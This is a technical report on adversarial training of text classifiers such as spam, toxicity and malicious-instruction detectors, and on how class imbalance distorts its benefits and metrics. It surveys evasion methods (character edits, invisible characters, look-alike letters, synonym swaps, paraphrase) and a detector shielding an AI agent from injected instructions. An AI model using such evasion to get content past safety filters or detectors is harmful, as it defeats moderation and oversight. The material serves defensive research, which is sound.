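# Adversarial training of text classifiers and the effect of class imbalance

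## Text classifiers, evasion and rare classes

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text to one of a few classes. Email providers use text classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, social media platforms to find abusive posts, and companies that run chatbots to screen what users type in. In most classifiers, a model trained on labelled examples gives each message a score, and the classifier flags every message that scores above a chosen threshold. In a spam filter, a high score means that the message resembles the spam in the training data. Spam, which the filter is meant to catch, is the positive class, and legitimate mail is the negative class. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also flags more legitimate mail.

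Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. An evasion attack changes an input after training so that the classifier gets it wrong but a human reader still understands it the same way. The changed input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004, about a decade before the better-known work on images. It distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training process. It lists adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, among the few defences that have held up under strong attacks. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unchanged inputs.

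Spam, toxic comments and malicious prompts are usually rare compared with harmless text. There is evidence that this rarity can weaken or even reverse the benefit of adversarial training.

### How attackers change a message

The crudest attacks change single characters, such as by replacing a letter with a digit, dropping a letter or adding a stray space. Readers barely notice these changes, but the altered text no longer splits into the fragments the model learned. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve published attack methods against sentiment and abuse classifiers and collected about 1.5 million successful adversarial examples. The method with the most successes changes characters, and on average it altered only about a fifth of the words in a text.

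Character changes are also the easiest to repair. *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) notes that a spell checker can fix misspellings and a word segmenter can restore spacing. Mild changes may not fool the classifier at all. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) altered letters, added spaces and appended a friendly closing phrase to a handful of spam text messages, but the filter did not reclassify any of them from spam to legitimate. It had missed one message in its original form but caught it after the letters were changed.

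Some attacks exploit the way computers store text. Some character codes display nothing, and some letters of other alphabets look like Latin ones, so two messages can look identical on the screen but give the model different input. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested such changes on nine detectors of machine-written text and found them among the most damaging of eleven attacks. Invisible characters, at least, are simple to remedy. A cleaning step that removes them, along with other irregularities, restored 97% of the documents exactly. Salman and Islam (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, also distinguish perceptible from imperceptible changes in their tests of the SMS filters that phone users rely on.

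Word substitution is harder to undo, because no cleaning step can distinguish a swapped-in synonym from a word the writer chose. It can also change the meaning it is supposed to preserve. One attack in the benchmark of Asthana and colleagues replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a review's description of the acting. Crowd workers who judged a sample of successful attacks found that about 81% of the texts from abuse datasets still deserved their original label, compared with roughly half of those from sentiment datasets. The rest are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, since a filter makes no mistake by letting through an insult that the attack has made harmless.

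Paraphrase changes the text most, rewriting whole sentences, now often with a large language model. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses a language model this way to produce training examples for a detector. Heavier rewriting does not always evade detection better. In Shill and Nandi's experiments, one leading detector caught 74% of machine-written texts when they were unaltered, 68% after an established paraphrasing tool had rewritten them, and 30% after synonym substitution.

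Attacks outside the laboratory are less well documented. Vassilev and colleagues describe one case in which analysts found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which did not require the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

### One-sided and two-sided attacks

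In a one-sided attack, attackers change only positives, to make them look negative. A spammer, for example, gains nothing by making someone's legitimate mail look like spam. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) include this asymmetry in their formal definition of the problem. They call one class "sensitive" and require only that an input flagged as sensitive stays flagged after any sufficiently small change. Their leading example is spam, and they apply the same logic to malware, hate speech and financial fraud.

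An attack that alters only the messages a filter is meant to catch cannot raise the number of false positives. In the spam experiments in *Adversarial classification* (2018), the filter's false-positive rate was the same with and without the attack because the simulated attacker left legitimate messages unchanged. Asthana and colleagues, who attacked only toxic comments in their abuse datasets, mention in a footnote, however, that someone might trick another user into posting text that triggers an abuse filter, to get that user banned. They expect this to be much less common than plain evasion, and the same seems true of spam.

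A two-sided attack changes examples of both classes. Research benchmarks easily produce two-sided attacks, because an attack program run on a whole test set targets every message. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) gives an example in which a classifier switches its label for a harmless complaint about the US immigration system to "toxic" after a trivial edit to the country's name, which an abuser would have no reason to make.

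Changes to negatives still matter because they also happen without an attacker. Shill and Nandi note that grammar correction, formatting and stray invisible characters routinely alter human writing. They measured how often a detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one simple detector, inserting invisible characters into only the machine-written texts appeared to raise this figure from 0.75 to nearly 1. When the human texts had the same insertions, it fell to 0.58. A threshold that had flagged 1% of the unchanged human texts now flagged 98% of the changed ones, because the detector was reacting almost entirely to the insertions. A spam filter trained on rewritten spam and untouched legitimate mail could similarly learn to detect rewriting instead of spam.

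### Counting a filter's errors

The relevant measures are all calculated from four counts. The table gives these counts for an invented filter and 1,000 messages, of which 80 are spam. In the second row, the spammers have rewritten all 80 spam messages, and the legitimate mail is unchanged.

| | Spam caught | Spam missed | Legitimate flagged | Legitimate passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, unchanged spam | 60 | 20 | 10 | 910 |
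| Filter, rewritten spam | 24 | 56 | 10 | 910 |
| Filter that never flags | 0 | 80 | 0 | 920 |

Recall is the share of positives that the filter catches, 60 out of 80 or 75% in the first row. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, 10 out of 920 or about 1.1%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, 60 out of 70 or about 86%. Clean accuracy is the share of all unchanged messages that the filter classifies correctly, 970 out of 1,000 or 97%.

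Attacked accuracy is accuracy on adversarial examples. In a one-sided attack every adversarial example is a positive, so attacked accuracy equals attacked recall, which here is 24 out of 80, or 30%. Some evaluations compute accuracy over the rewritten spam and the untouched legitimate mail together, which gives 93.4% for the same filter under the same attack.

The choice of metric changes how bad published results look. Rusert and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean recall, the share of offensive tweets that a classifier catches. Their most damaging attack cut one classifier's recall from 69% to 23%. The test set held 240 offensive and 620 inoffensive tweets, and the attack altered only the offensive ones, so accuracy on the full set would have dropped by only about 13 points.

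The last row of the table describes a filter that labels every message legitimate. It gets all 920 legitimate messages right and so scores 92% accuracy, with a recall of zero. No evasion attack can lower its score, because it catches nothing to begin with. The natural test set of Furniturewala and Zubiaga has a similar imbalance, with 583 toxic and 6,817 non-toxic comments, so a classifier that called every comment harmless would be right 92.1% of the time. On the SMS test set of Hummel and colleagues, which has 71 spam messages out of 558, labelling every message legitimate would give 87.3% accuracy. Their filter reached 98.75%, but its recall, 66 of the 71 spam messages, is better evidence that it works.

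A useless classifier can also achieve perfect recall. Pfrommer and colleagues observe that if the threshold moves far enough, the classifier assigns every input to the sensitive class. A mail filter that did this would be impossible to evade, but it would block all legitimate mail. Recall should therefore be reported with the false-positive rate.

### Three things called imbalance

Researchers use the word "imbalance" for three different quantities, and a single experiment can involve all of them.

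*Training imbalance* means that the classes have unequal numbers of examples in the training data. With 80 spam and 920 legitimate messages, the imbalance ratio is 920 divided by 80, or 11.5. The imbalance affects what the filter learns, because ordinary training reduces the average error over all examples, and legitimate messages carry most of the weight in that average when they are the majority.

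*Prevalence* is the share of positives in the traffic a filter runs on, or in the test set that stands in for that traffic. Changing prevalence doesn't change the filter, so recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as long as the spam and legitimate mail remain of the same kind, but accuracy and precision change. Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on comments from the Jigsaw dataset and measured their accuracy on two test sets. It was 78 to 80% on a set with equal classes and 94 to 95% on one with the natural class proportions. BERT scored 78.35% and 94.88%. A recall of about 59% and a false-positive rate of about 2% would produce both scores, so the mix of comments alone could account for the difference of about 16.5 points.

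The last quantity is the *class make-up of the adversarial examples*, which papers often don't state. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked their BERT model on the 7,400 comments of the natural test set, 5,026 attacks succeeded. At most 583 of those comments could have been toxic, so at least 88% of the successful attacks pushed a harmless comment towards "toxic". Attacked accuracy on such a collection therefore mostly measures resistance to false alarms that few real attackers would try to cause.

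The class make-up of the adversarial examples also matters in training. Suppose an engineer has 80 spam messages and 920 legitimate ones, and adds one rewritten copy of each spam message to the training data. The imbalance ratio falls from 11.5 to 5.75. If the engineer instead adds a rewritten copy of every message, the ratio stays at 11.5 and 92% of the new examples are legitimate mail. Adding only rewritten spam exposes the filter both to rewritten messages and to more spam, so either could explain an improvement in recall. Training a second filter with plain duplicates of the 80 spam messages in place of the rewritten copies would help separate the two effects.

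For these reasons, a finding about one quantity does not carry over to the others. A filter that does well on a test set with 8% spam may have been trained on balanced data, in which case its success is not evidence that it can learn from scarce positives. Balancing the training data does not make spam more common in the inbox. Varying the training ratio may produce different results under a two-sided attack than under one that changes only the spam.

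### What "counterproductive" means

Adversarial training is counterproductive when it produces a worse classifier than ordinary training on the same data would. Any such claim has to specify the measure of performance, because the same classifier can be better by one measure and worse by another.

Adversarial training could raise the invented filter's overall accuracy under attack while lowering its attacked recall of spam, the rare class. The original filter caught 24 of the 80 rewritten spam messages and flagged 10 legitimate ones. If an adversarially trained replacement caught 20 and flagged 2, accuracy over all 1,000 messages would rise from 93.4% to 93.8%, because eight fewer false alarms outweigh four more missed spam messages. Attacked recall would fall from 30% to 25%.

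The replacement filter may simply have a higher threshold for flagging spam. Its false-positive rate has dropped from 1.1% to 0.2%, and with a lower threshold it might catch more spam than the original with the same number of false alarms. A fair test would compare the filters at equal false-positive rates. Shill and Nandi set each threshold to flag 1% of unchanged human texts and keep it fixed during the attack. They criticise an earlier benchmark for refitting the threshold to every attack, which hides any rise in false alarms.

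Published results can be just as mixed. Furniturewala and Zubiaga retrained their BERT model on three unchanged comments for every adversarial one. Accuracy on attacked comments rose from zero to 65.8%, but clean accuracy on the natural mix of comments fell from 94.9% to 88.7%, below the 92.1% that a classifier would get by never flagging anything. If the comments in the attacked test had the same make-up as the successful attacks overall, that classifier would also have scored higher there, with at least 88%. The retrained model may still catch more toxic comments than the original did, but accuracy is the only measure reported for this comparison, and it doesn't show whether that happened.

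## How classifiers are trained on perturbed text

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters until its average loss on the training examples is as small as possible. The loss on an example is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and the usual choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. Adversarial training aims instead for a small loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this aim as a single problem, which in slightly more general notation is

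$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a message, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's parameters and $L$ the loss. $S(x)$ is the set of versions of $x$ that the attacker may send, including $x$ itself. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the version with the highest loss. The defender chooses $\theta$ to minimise the average of that loss over all messages, which is the outer minimisation.

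Suppose a filter assigns a spam message a 0.9 probability of being spam, for a loss of 0.11. If the worst permitted rewording lowers the probability to 0.2, the loss rises to 1.61, and this higher loss enters the average. Training alternates between the two problems. For each small batch of examples, the program searches for versions with high loss under the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. If the worst-case loss falls to nearly zero, no change within $S(x)$ can fool the classifier on those examples. This guarantee doesn't extend to changes outside $S(x)$, so a filter trained on synonym swaps has no guarantee against invisible characters.

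Because the objective is an average over training examples, it weights each class by its share of the data. When 10% of the training messages are spam, the objective equals 0.1 times the mean worst-case loss on spam plus 0.9 times the mean worst-case loss on legitimate mail. Reducing the mean for legitimate mail by 0.1 therefore lowers the objective as much as reducing the mean for spam by 0.9. The formula also lets the attacker change every example, which suits the image benchmarks that Mądry and colleagues used, since the classifier is not trying to catch any particular class. To describe a one-sided attack, the defender sets $S(x)$ for each legitimate message to contain only that message.

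### The mixing weight

Many training schemes keep some unchanged data in the objective, to limit the loss of clean accuracy. They minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on unchanged examples and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the average loss on adversarial ones. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives training on adversarial examples alone. The mixed loss goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who attached $\alpha$ to the clean term instead. They used 0.5, which makes the two conventions agree, and did not explore other values because the first guess worked well enough.

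The choice of $\alpha$ can matter a good deal. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* describes a detector that removes suspicious sentences from documents before an AI agent reads them, and tests nine positive values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.4. With paraphrased training examples and $\alpha$ at only 0.05, the agent completed 41.7% of ordinary tasks on one benchmark, down from 57.6%.

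The mixing weight can also unintentionally change the balance between classes. Suppose 10% of the unchanged messages are spam and the adversarial term covers only rewritten spam. At $\alpha = 0.5$, spam then accounts for 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55% of the total weight. If the adversarial term instead covers the whole training set, with spam rewritten and legitimate mail unchanged, spam's share stays at 10%. The malicious-instruction detector uses the second approach, since its adversarial term covers every sentence of an altered document, including the benign ones. Its training also uses a class-balanced loss, which weights each sentence by the inverse of its class's frequency, because benign sentences far outnumber malicious ones.

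### Why the worst change is hard to find in text

Pixel values can change in small steps, so an attack program can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to change each one to raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues found little sign that this search gets stuck at mediocre solutions. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, the final losses for each image fell in a narrow range. A permitted version of the image with a much higher loss could still exist, but gradient-based attackers would have trouble finding it too.

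A text classifier typically receives each word as a choice from a fixed vocabulary, encoded as a long row of zeros with a single 1. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) points out that such an input does not admit an infinitesimal change. An attacker has to replace whole words or characters, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If a message has 50 words, each with ten acceptable substitutes, an attacker who changes exactly three words has 19,600 ways to pick the positions and 1,000 combinations of substitutes for each, which gives 19.6 million candidate messages to search. Training would have to repeat this search for every message whenever the classifier's parameters changed.

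Attack programs therefore take shortcuts. Xu, He and colleagues (2022) describe a common one in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*. The attack ranks the words by their influence on the classifier's output, then searches only among the most influential. A greedy version picks the best substitute for one word at a time. In the example, the ranking takes about 500 trial classifications and the substitutions another 30. The greedy search can miss pairs of changes that work only together, and Xu and colleagues note that it usually finds weak adversarial examples. Training on weak examples underestimates the inner maximum, so a filter can look robust during training and still fail against an attacker that searches more thoroughly.

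Xu and colleagues' own method turns the discrete search into a continuous one. It gives every possible substitute at every position a probability, uses gradients to adjust the probabilities so that messages drawn from them have a high loss, and penalises distributions that change too many words. The program can then process many messages at once, which makes the method practical during training. However, Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, recall that finding the successful evasion that takes the attacker the least effort is NP-hard even for a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

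The three training procedures below deal with this differently. Text augmentation searches among real texts, but only rarely. Embedding perturbation gives up real texts to make the search fast. Iterated retraining repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

### Text augmentation

An engineer who uses text augmentation first trains a classifier in the ordinary way, then runs an attack program that rewrites the training messages to try to make the classifier mislabel them. The engineer keeps the rewritten messages that the classifier gets wrong, checks that the original label still fits each one, adds them to the training data and trains again.

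The attack is the slow part of adversarial training. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) presents A2T, a training process built around an attack designed to be fast.

Checking labels takes human or machine effort, and it may have little effect on the finished classifier. *TaeBench* (2024) tests this by adding toxic adversarial examples to the Jigsaw comments, with quality-filtered examples in one version of the training data and an equal number of unfiltered ones in another. DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, missed 14.6% of adversarial toxic comments after training on the filtered examples and 16.6% after training on the unfiltered ones. A second classifier, detoxify, missed 23.3% with the filtered examples and 22.9% with the unfiltered ones. The experiment had no control with plain duplicates of toxic comments, so it cannot separate the effect of the rewriting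 from that of extra positives.

Some schemes do not run an attack. In the paraphrase version of *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, a language model instructed to preserve the attacker's goal rewrites each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles, producing up to 21 rewrites. The researchers discarded rewrites that they could not parse or that repeated another, but did not require the rest to fool the detector. They generated the rewrites once and used them for every value of $\alpha$. This takes much less computation than an attack, and the number of rewrites per instruction does not depend on how good the detector already is.

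Text augmentation directly affects class proportions because it changes the number of examples. Suppose a training set has 1,000 spam and 9,000 legitimate messages, and every attempted rewrite is usable.

| Training set | Spam | Legitimate | Spam share | Imbalance ratio | Adversarial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 9 | 0% |
| Plus one copy of every spam message | 2,000 | 9,000 | 18% | 4.5 | 9% |
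| Plus one copy of every message | 2,000 | 18,000 | 10% | 9 | 50% |

If all examples count equally, the adversarial share has the same role as $\alpha$. Copying only the spam raises spam's share of the data and makes adversarial examples 9% of the set, compared with 50% when every message is copied. It also gives the filter no altered legitimate mail, so signs of rewriting can become a shortcut to the spam label. Copying every message removes that shortcut, but 9,000 of the 10,000 new examples are then legitimate mail. To compare copying spam only with copying both classes, using the same amount of adversarial data, an engineer could copy 100 spam and 900 legitimate messages. Spam would remain 10% of the data, and adversarial examples would make up 9%, as they do with copies of spam only.

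The proportions shift again when only successful attacks are added to the training data. An attack can succeed only on a message that the classifier labels correctly, and a classifier trained on few positives often misses many of them. Suppose the first filter catches 700 of the 1,000 spam messages and passes 8,900 of the 9,000 legitimate ones, and the attack succeeds on 80% of the correctly classified messages in each class. This adds 560 adversarial spam messages and 7,120 adversarial legitimate ones. Spam then falls from 10% of the training data to 8.8% (1,560 of 17,680 messages), even though the procedure treats both classes alike. The 300 spam messages that the filter missed, which may be the most useful to learn from, supply no adversarial examples.

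Weighting the loss can offset these shifts. With 1,000 spam and 9,000 legitimate messages, a class-balanced loss counts each spam message nine times as heavily as a legitimate one, so each class carries half the total weight. After the engineer adds a rewritten copy of every spam message, the factor should drop to 4.5. If it stays at nine, spam carries two thirds of the weight, and the filter will probably flag more legitimate mail for reasons unrelated to the attack. With the correct factor, each class again carries half the weight, but the original spam's share falls from half to a quarter because the rewritten copies carry the other quarter.

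### Embedding perturbation

A neural network first replaces each word in a message with an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that it has learned for that word. Unlike words, these numbers can be changed by small amounts, so Miyato and colleagues applied the attack to the embeddings instead.

The procedure takes place within each training step. The program strings together the embeddings of all the words in a message into one long vector $s$ and computes the loss. It then computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $s$, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the embeddings a fixed distance $\epsilon$ in that direction:

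$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s L(\theta, s, y).$$

Finally, it computes the loss at $s + r$, adds this to the loss on the unchanged message and updates the parameters. Miyato and colleagues write the formula with a minus sign because they take the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, which falls as the loss rises. If a message had two numbers and the gradient of the loss were (3, 4), the gradient's length would be 5, and with $\epsilon = 1$ the shift would be (0.6, 0.8). This one-step calculation is called the fast gradient method. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier version, the fast gradient sign method, keeps only the sign of each entry. It would give (1, 1), moving all the numbers equally far, even if some have little effect on the loss.

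A single step follows a straight line, whereas the loss usually curves. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used as their main attack, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$r_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(r_t + \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_2}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $g_t$ is the gradient at $s + r_t$. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ shortens the total shift to length $\epsilon$ whenever it is longer. With $\epsilon = 1$ and steps of 0.4, three steps in the same direction would reach 1.2, and the projection would bring the shift back to 1. Mądry and colleagues apply the sign version of the step to images, with a limit on each pixel rather than on total length. Every extra step requires another pass through the network, so training with ten steps is many times slower than training with one.

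Training could make the embeddings so large that a shift of length $\epsilon$ makes no difference. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, weighting each word by how often it occurs. They also tested whether the direction of the shift matters by replacing it with random noise of a comparable size. Every version with adversarial shifts did better on their film-review test than every version with random ones. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a shift along it hardly changes the loss.

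That test measured accuracy on ordinary reviews. Miyato and colleagues propose the method as a way to keep the classifier from overfitting, not as a defence, because a shifted embedding corresponds to no actual word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embeddings. Only experiments can show whether it also protects against rewritten text. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, training on shifted vectors gave nearly the same trade-off between security and usefulness as training on paraphrases, although those vectors represented whole sentences in context.

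Miyato and colleagues perturb every labelled example and give equal weight to the average losses on clean and perturbed text ($\alpha = 0.5$). Each message has one perturbed version, whether or not the classifier gets it wrong, so the classes keep their original proportions. With 1,000 spam and 9,000 legitimate messages, 90% of the perturbations in each pass through the data push legitimate mail towards spam. The perturbation has the same size $\epsilon$ for both classes. Furniturewala and Zubiaga set $\epsilon$ to 1.0 when they applied the fast gradient method to toxicity classifiers.

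Adversarial training can easily be limited to one class, and the program that trains the malicious-instruction detector does this by shifting only the vectors of malicious sentences. It starts at a random point within the permitted range, takes one signed-gradient step and clips the result so that no number moves by more than 25% of the average size of the numbers in its part of the vector. The class-balanced loss then determines how much weight the shifted sentences get relative to the benign majority.

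Miyato and colleagues also describe a variant, virtual adversarial training, that cannot be made one-sided in this way. It looks for the shift that most changes the classifier's output, regardless of the correct label, so it can use unlabelled messages. Because nobody has marked which of those messages are spam, the program has to perturb them all, and the mix of classes is whatever the unlabelled collection contains.

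### Iterated retraining

A filter retrained once on past evasions can still be vulnerable to new attacks. Li and Vorobeychik write that adding synthetic adversarial examples and retraining a single time offers no significant robustness, and they propose repeating both steps instead. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) presents this as an algorithm called RAD, short for "retraining with adversarial examples".

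RAD starts by training a classifier on the original data. It then attacks that classifier by modifying every malicious training example, adds each resulting evasion that is not yet in the data, and trains a new classifier on the enlarged set. The next round attacks the new classifier, again starting from the original malicious examples. The algorithm stops when a round produces no new evasions, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in the experiments. Both the learning method and the attack can be replaced. In one experiment, the researchers used an attack based on a model of human behaviour, which they fitted to data from people who had tried to get emails past a spam filter.

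Li and colleagues define the quantity that the defender wants to keep small, the adversarial risk, as

$$L_A(\theta) = \sum_{\text{legitimate } x} L(\theta, x, y) \;+ \sum_{\text{spam } x} L\big(\theta, O(\theta, x), y\big),$$

plus a penalty on large parameters. $O(\theta, x)$ is the version of $x$ that a spammer sends when facing the classifier with parameters $\theta$. This is a one-sided objective, because legitimate messages appear only in their original form. It also differs from the min-max objective in its picture of the attacker. Li and colleagues' spammer balances the benefit of looking legitimate against the cost of departing from the original message, and leaves the message alone if the filter already misses it or if no affordable change would get it through.

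Minimising the adversarial risk directly is hard because the spammer's reply changes whenever the parameters change. An exact method that treats the filter and spammer as players in a game could handle only about 10 to 30 features, while RAD handled 2,000. Li and colleagues prove that RAD's final training loss is an upper bound on the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier of the same kind could achieve on the training data.

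The proof depends on the stopping rule. When the algorithm stops, the training data already contain the spammer's reply to the final classifier for every spam message, so the final training loss includes every term of that classifier's adversarial risk. It also includes the losses on original spam and on evasions from earlier rounds, which cannot be negative. The training loss is therefore at least as large as the final classifier's adversarial risk, which is at least as large as the minimum. If the final training loss is small, the filter withstands this spammer on the training messages, but a large loss does not show that it fails, because the additional terms may account for most of the total.

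The guarantee covers only the training messages, not future spam, and it assumes that the algorithm's attack finds the spammer's best reply. If real spammers search better, the bound no longer applies to them. Li and colleagues partly address this with an attack that improves one feature at a time and restarts from many random points. For that attack they prove a weaker bound, which holds with high probability and contains an extra term. The term grows with the number of malicious examples and with the chance that the search misses the best reply. In their tests, that chance fell quickly as they added restarts. Li and Vorobeychik add that the guarantee fails when training generates new adversarial examples between individual parameter updates, as Goodfellow and colleagues' scheme does.

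Iterated retraining can change class proportions much more than a single round of augmentation. In the example of 1,000 spam and 9,000 legitimate messages, ten rounds that each add one new evasion per original spam message would bring the spam count to 11,000, or 55% of the training data, making the rare class the majority. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm gives malicious examples more weight, and report that this did not noticeably harm performance on unchanged data. The collections for which the 2018 article gives figures were only moderately imbalanced. One was about 30% spam, and another had 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Whether the same holds when spam is 1% of the data remains an open question.

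Li and colleagues warn in a footnote that removing some of the added spam or giving it less weight, to restore the original balance, forfeits the guarantee that the training loss bounds the adversarial risk. In the example, each original spam message now has ten rewritten versions, so restoring the balance would mean giving each of the eleven a weight of one eleventh. A rewritten message that gets past the final filter would then add only one eleventh of its loss to the training total, which could leave the total well below the adversarial risk. The inequality would still hold after multiplying the training loss by eleven, but the engineer would learn very little about the filter from such a loose bound.

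## What mathematical models of two classes predict

A simple model of a spam filter lets us calculate exactly how class imbalance affects adversarial training. The filter gives each message a score and flags any message that scores above a threshold $t$. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, around a mean of $+m$ for spam and $-m$ for legitimate messages. Spam makes up a share $p$ of the training data, and an attacker can move a message's score by at most $e$. The data are unlimited, so training finds the threshold with the lowest error rate.

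The derivation and worked numbers below are original to this report. Published theorems confirm parts of the derivation and extend it to many features.

### The ordinary threshold

The share of messages that the filter gets wrong is

$$p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-m}{s}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-m-t}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The first term is missed spam and the second is false alarms. Raising $t$ a little adds missed spam in proportion to $p$ times the height of the spam curve at $t$, and removes false alarms in proportion to $1-p$ times the height of the legitimate curve. The error is smallest where the two balance. Taking logarithms of that equation gives

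$$\frac{2mt}{s^2} = L, \qquad L = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{s^2L}{2m}.$$

The quantity $2mt/s^2$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely a score of $t$ is for spam than for legitimate mail. $L$ is the logarithm of the odds against spam before the score is known. The filter flags a message when $2mt/s^2$ exceeds $L$. When the classes are equal in size, $L$ is zero and the threshold is midway between the two means. When 10% of mail is spam, the odds against spam are 9 to 1 and $L$ is 2.20.

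Let $m = 1$ and $s = 1$. At 10% spam, the threshold is 1.10, slightly above the average spam score, so the filter catches only 46% of unchanged spam and flags 1.8% of legitimate mail. The classes overlap heavily, which makes the effects below large.

### When the attack changes both classes

In a two-sided attack, the worst change lowers every spam score by $e$ and raises every legitimate score by $e$. Adversarial training therefore sees two classes with means $\pm(m-e)$, and the same derivation gives a threshold of

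$$t = \frac{s^2L}{2(m-e)},$$

provided that $e$ is smaller than $m$. When the classes are equal, $L$ is zero and the threshold doesn't move. When spam is rare, $L$ is positive and the threshold rises. Once the attack has pushed the classes together, a given score is weaker evidence of spam, while the odds against spam are as long as before. The filter therefore demands a higher score.

With $e = 0.5$ and 10% spam, adversarial training doubles the threshold from 1.10 to 2.20. Recall falls from 46% to 12% on unchanged spam and from 27% to 4% on attacked spam. Yet total error under attack improves from 12.2% to 9.9%, because false alarms on attacked legitimate mail drop from 5.5% to 0.35%. A filter that never flagged anything would have almost the same error, 10%. Whether adversarial training helps here therefore depends on whether it is judged by recall or by accuracy under attack.

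A linear filter trained on the shifted scores with the usual logarithmic loss reaches the same threshold, so the choice of loss doesn't explain this result. The thresholds match because, for two normal distributions with equal spread, the true probability of spam has exactly the form that such a filter fits.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved the general version for any number of features, with an attack limited in total length. They describe the attack as amplifying class imbalance, because it divides $L$ by $1 - e/m$. In the example $L$ doubles, so odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the adversarially trained filter sets its threshold as an ordinary one would if only 1.2% of messages were spam. They also prove that one classifier minimises both the clean and the attacked error when the classes are equally common,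 but that no classifier of any kind does so when they are not.

An ordinary classifier of this type makes the most errors when the classes are equal in size, because a skewed mix makes guessing easier. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, prove that an adversarially trained classifier's clean error can instead rise as the classes move away from equality, before falling again. In the one-score model this happens when $e$ exceeds half of $m$. For $e = 0.8$, cutting the share of spam from 50% to 40% raises the adversarially trained filter's clean error from 15.9% to 21.5%, while the ordinary filter's error falls slightly to 15.4%.

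How much the rare class loses depends on how well the features separate the classes. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, work out the rare class's attacked error for $n$ independent features with means $\pm\eta$ and unit variance, each open to a shift of $\epsilon$. With an imbalance ratio of $r$, the errors are

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\epsilon)}\right)$$

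after ordinary and adversarial training respectively. The second is larger whenever $r$ exceeds 1, so in this model two-sided adversarial training always makes the rare class easier to attack, however mild the imbalance. A simulation and an image experiment in the same paper agree with the theorem.

With one feature, $\eta = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $r = 9$, the formulas reproduce the attacked recalls of 27% and 4%. With 25 such features, they give 98.9% and 98.0%. The reversal remains, but the gap shrinks from 23 percentage points to 0.9. In this model, rarity alone therefore doesn't cause serious harm; the attack must also leave the positives hard to tell from negatives.

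### When only spam changes

In the one-sided version of the model, the attack lowers every spam score by $e$, to a mean of $m - e$, and leaves legitimate scores around $-m$. The point midway between the classes moves down to $-e/2$, and the distance between them shrinks to $2m - e$. The best threshold becomes

$$t = -\frac{e}{2} + \frac{s^2L}{2m-e}.$$

The two terms shift the best threshold in opposite directions. Spam now scores lower, so the threshold should be lower. But the classes are also closer together, so the score is weaker evidence and the prior odds against spam matter more, which raises the threshold.

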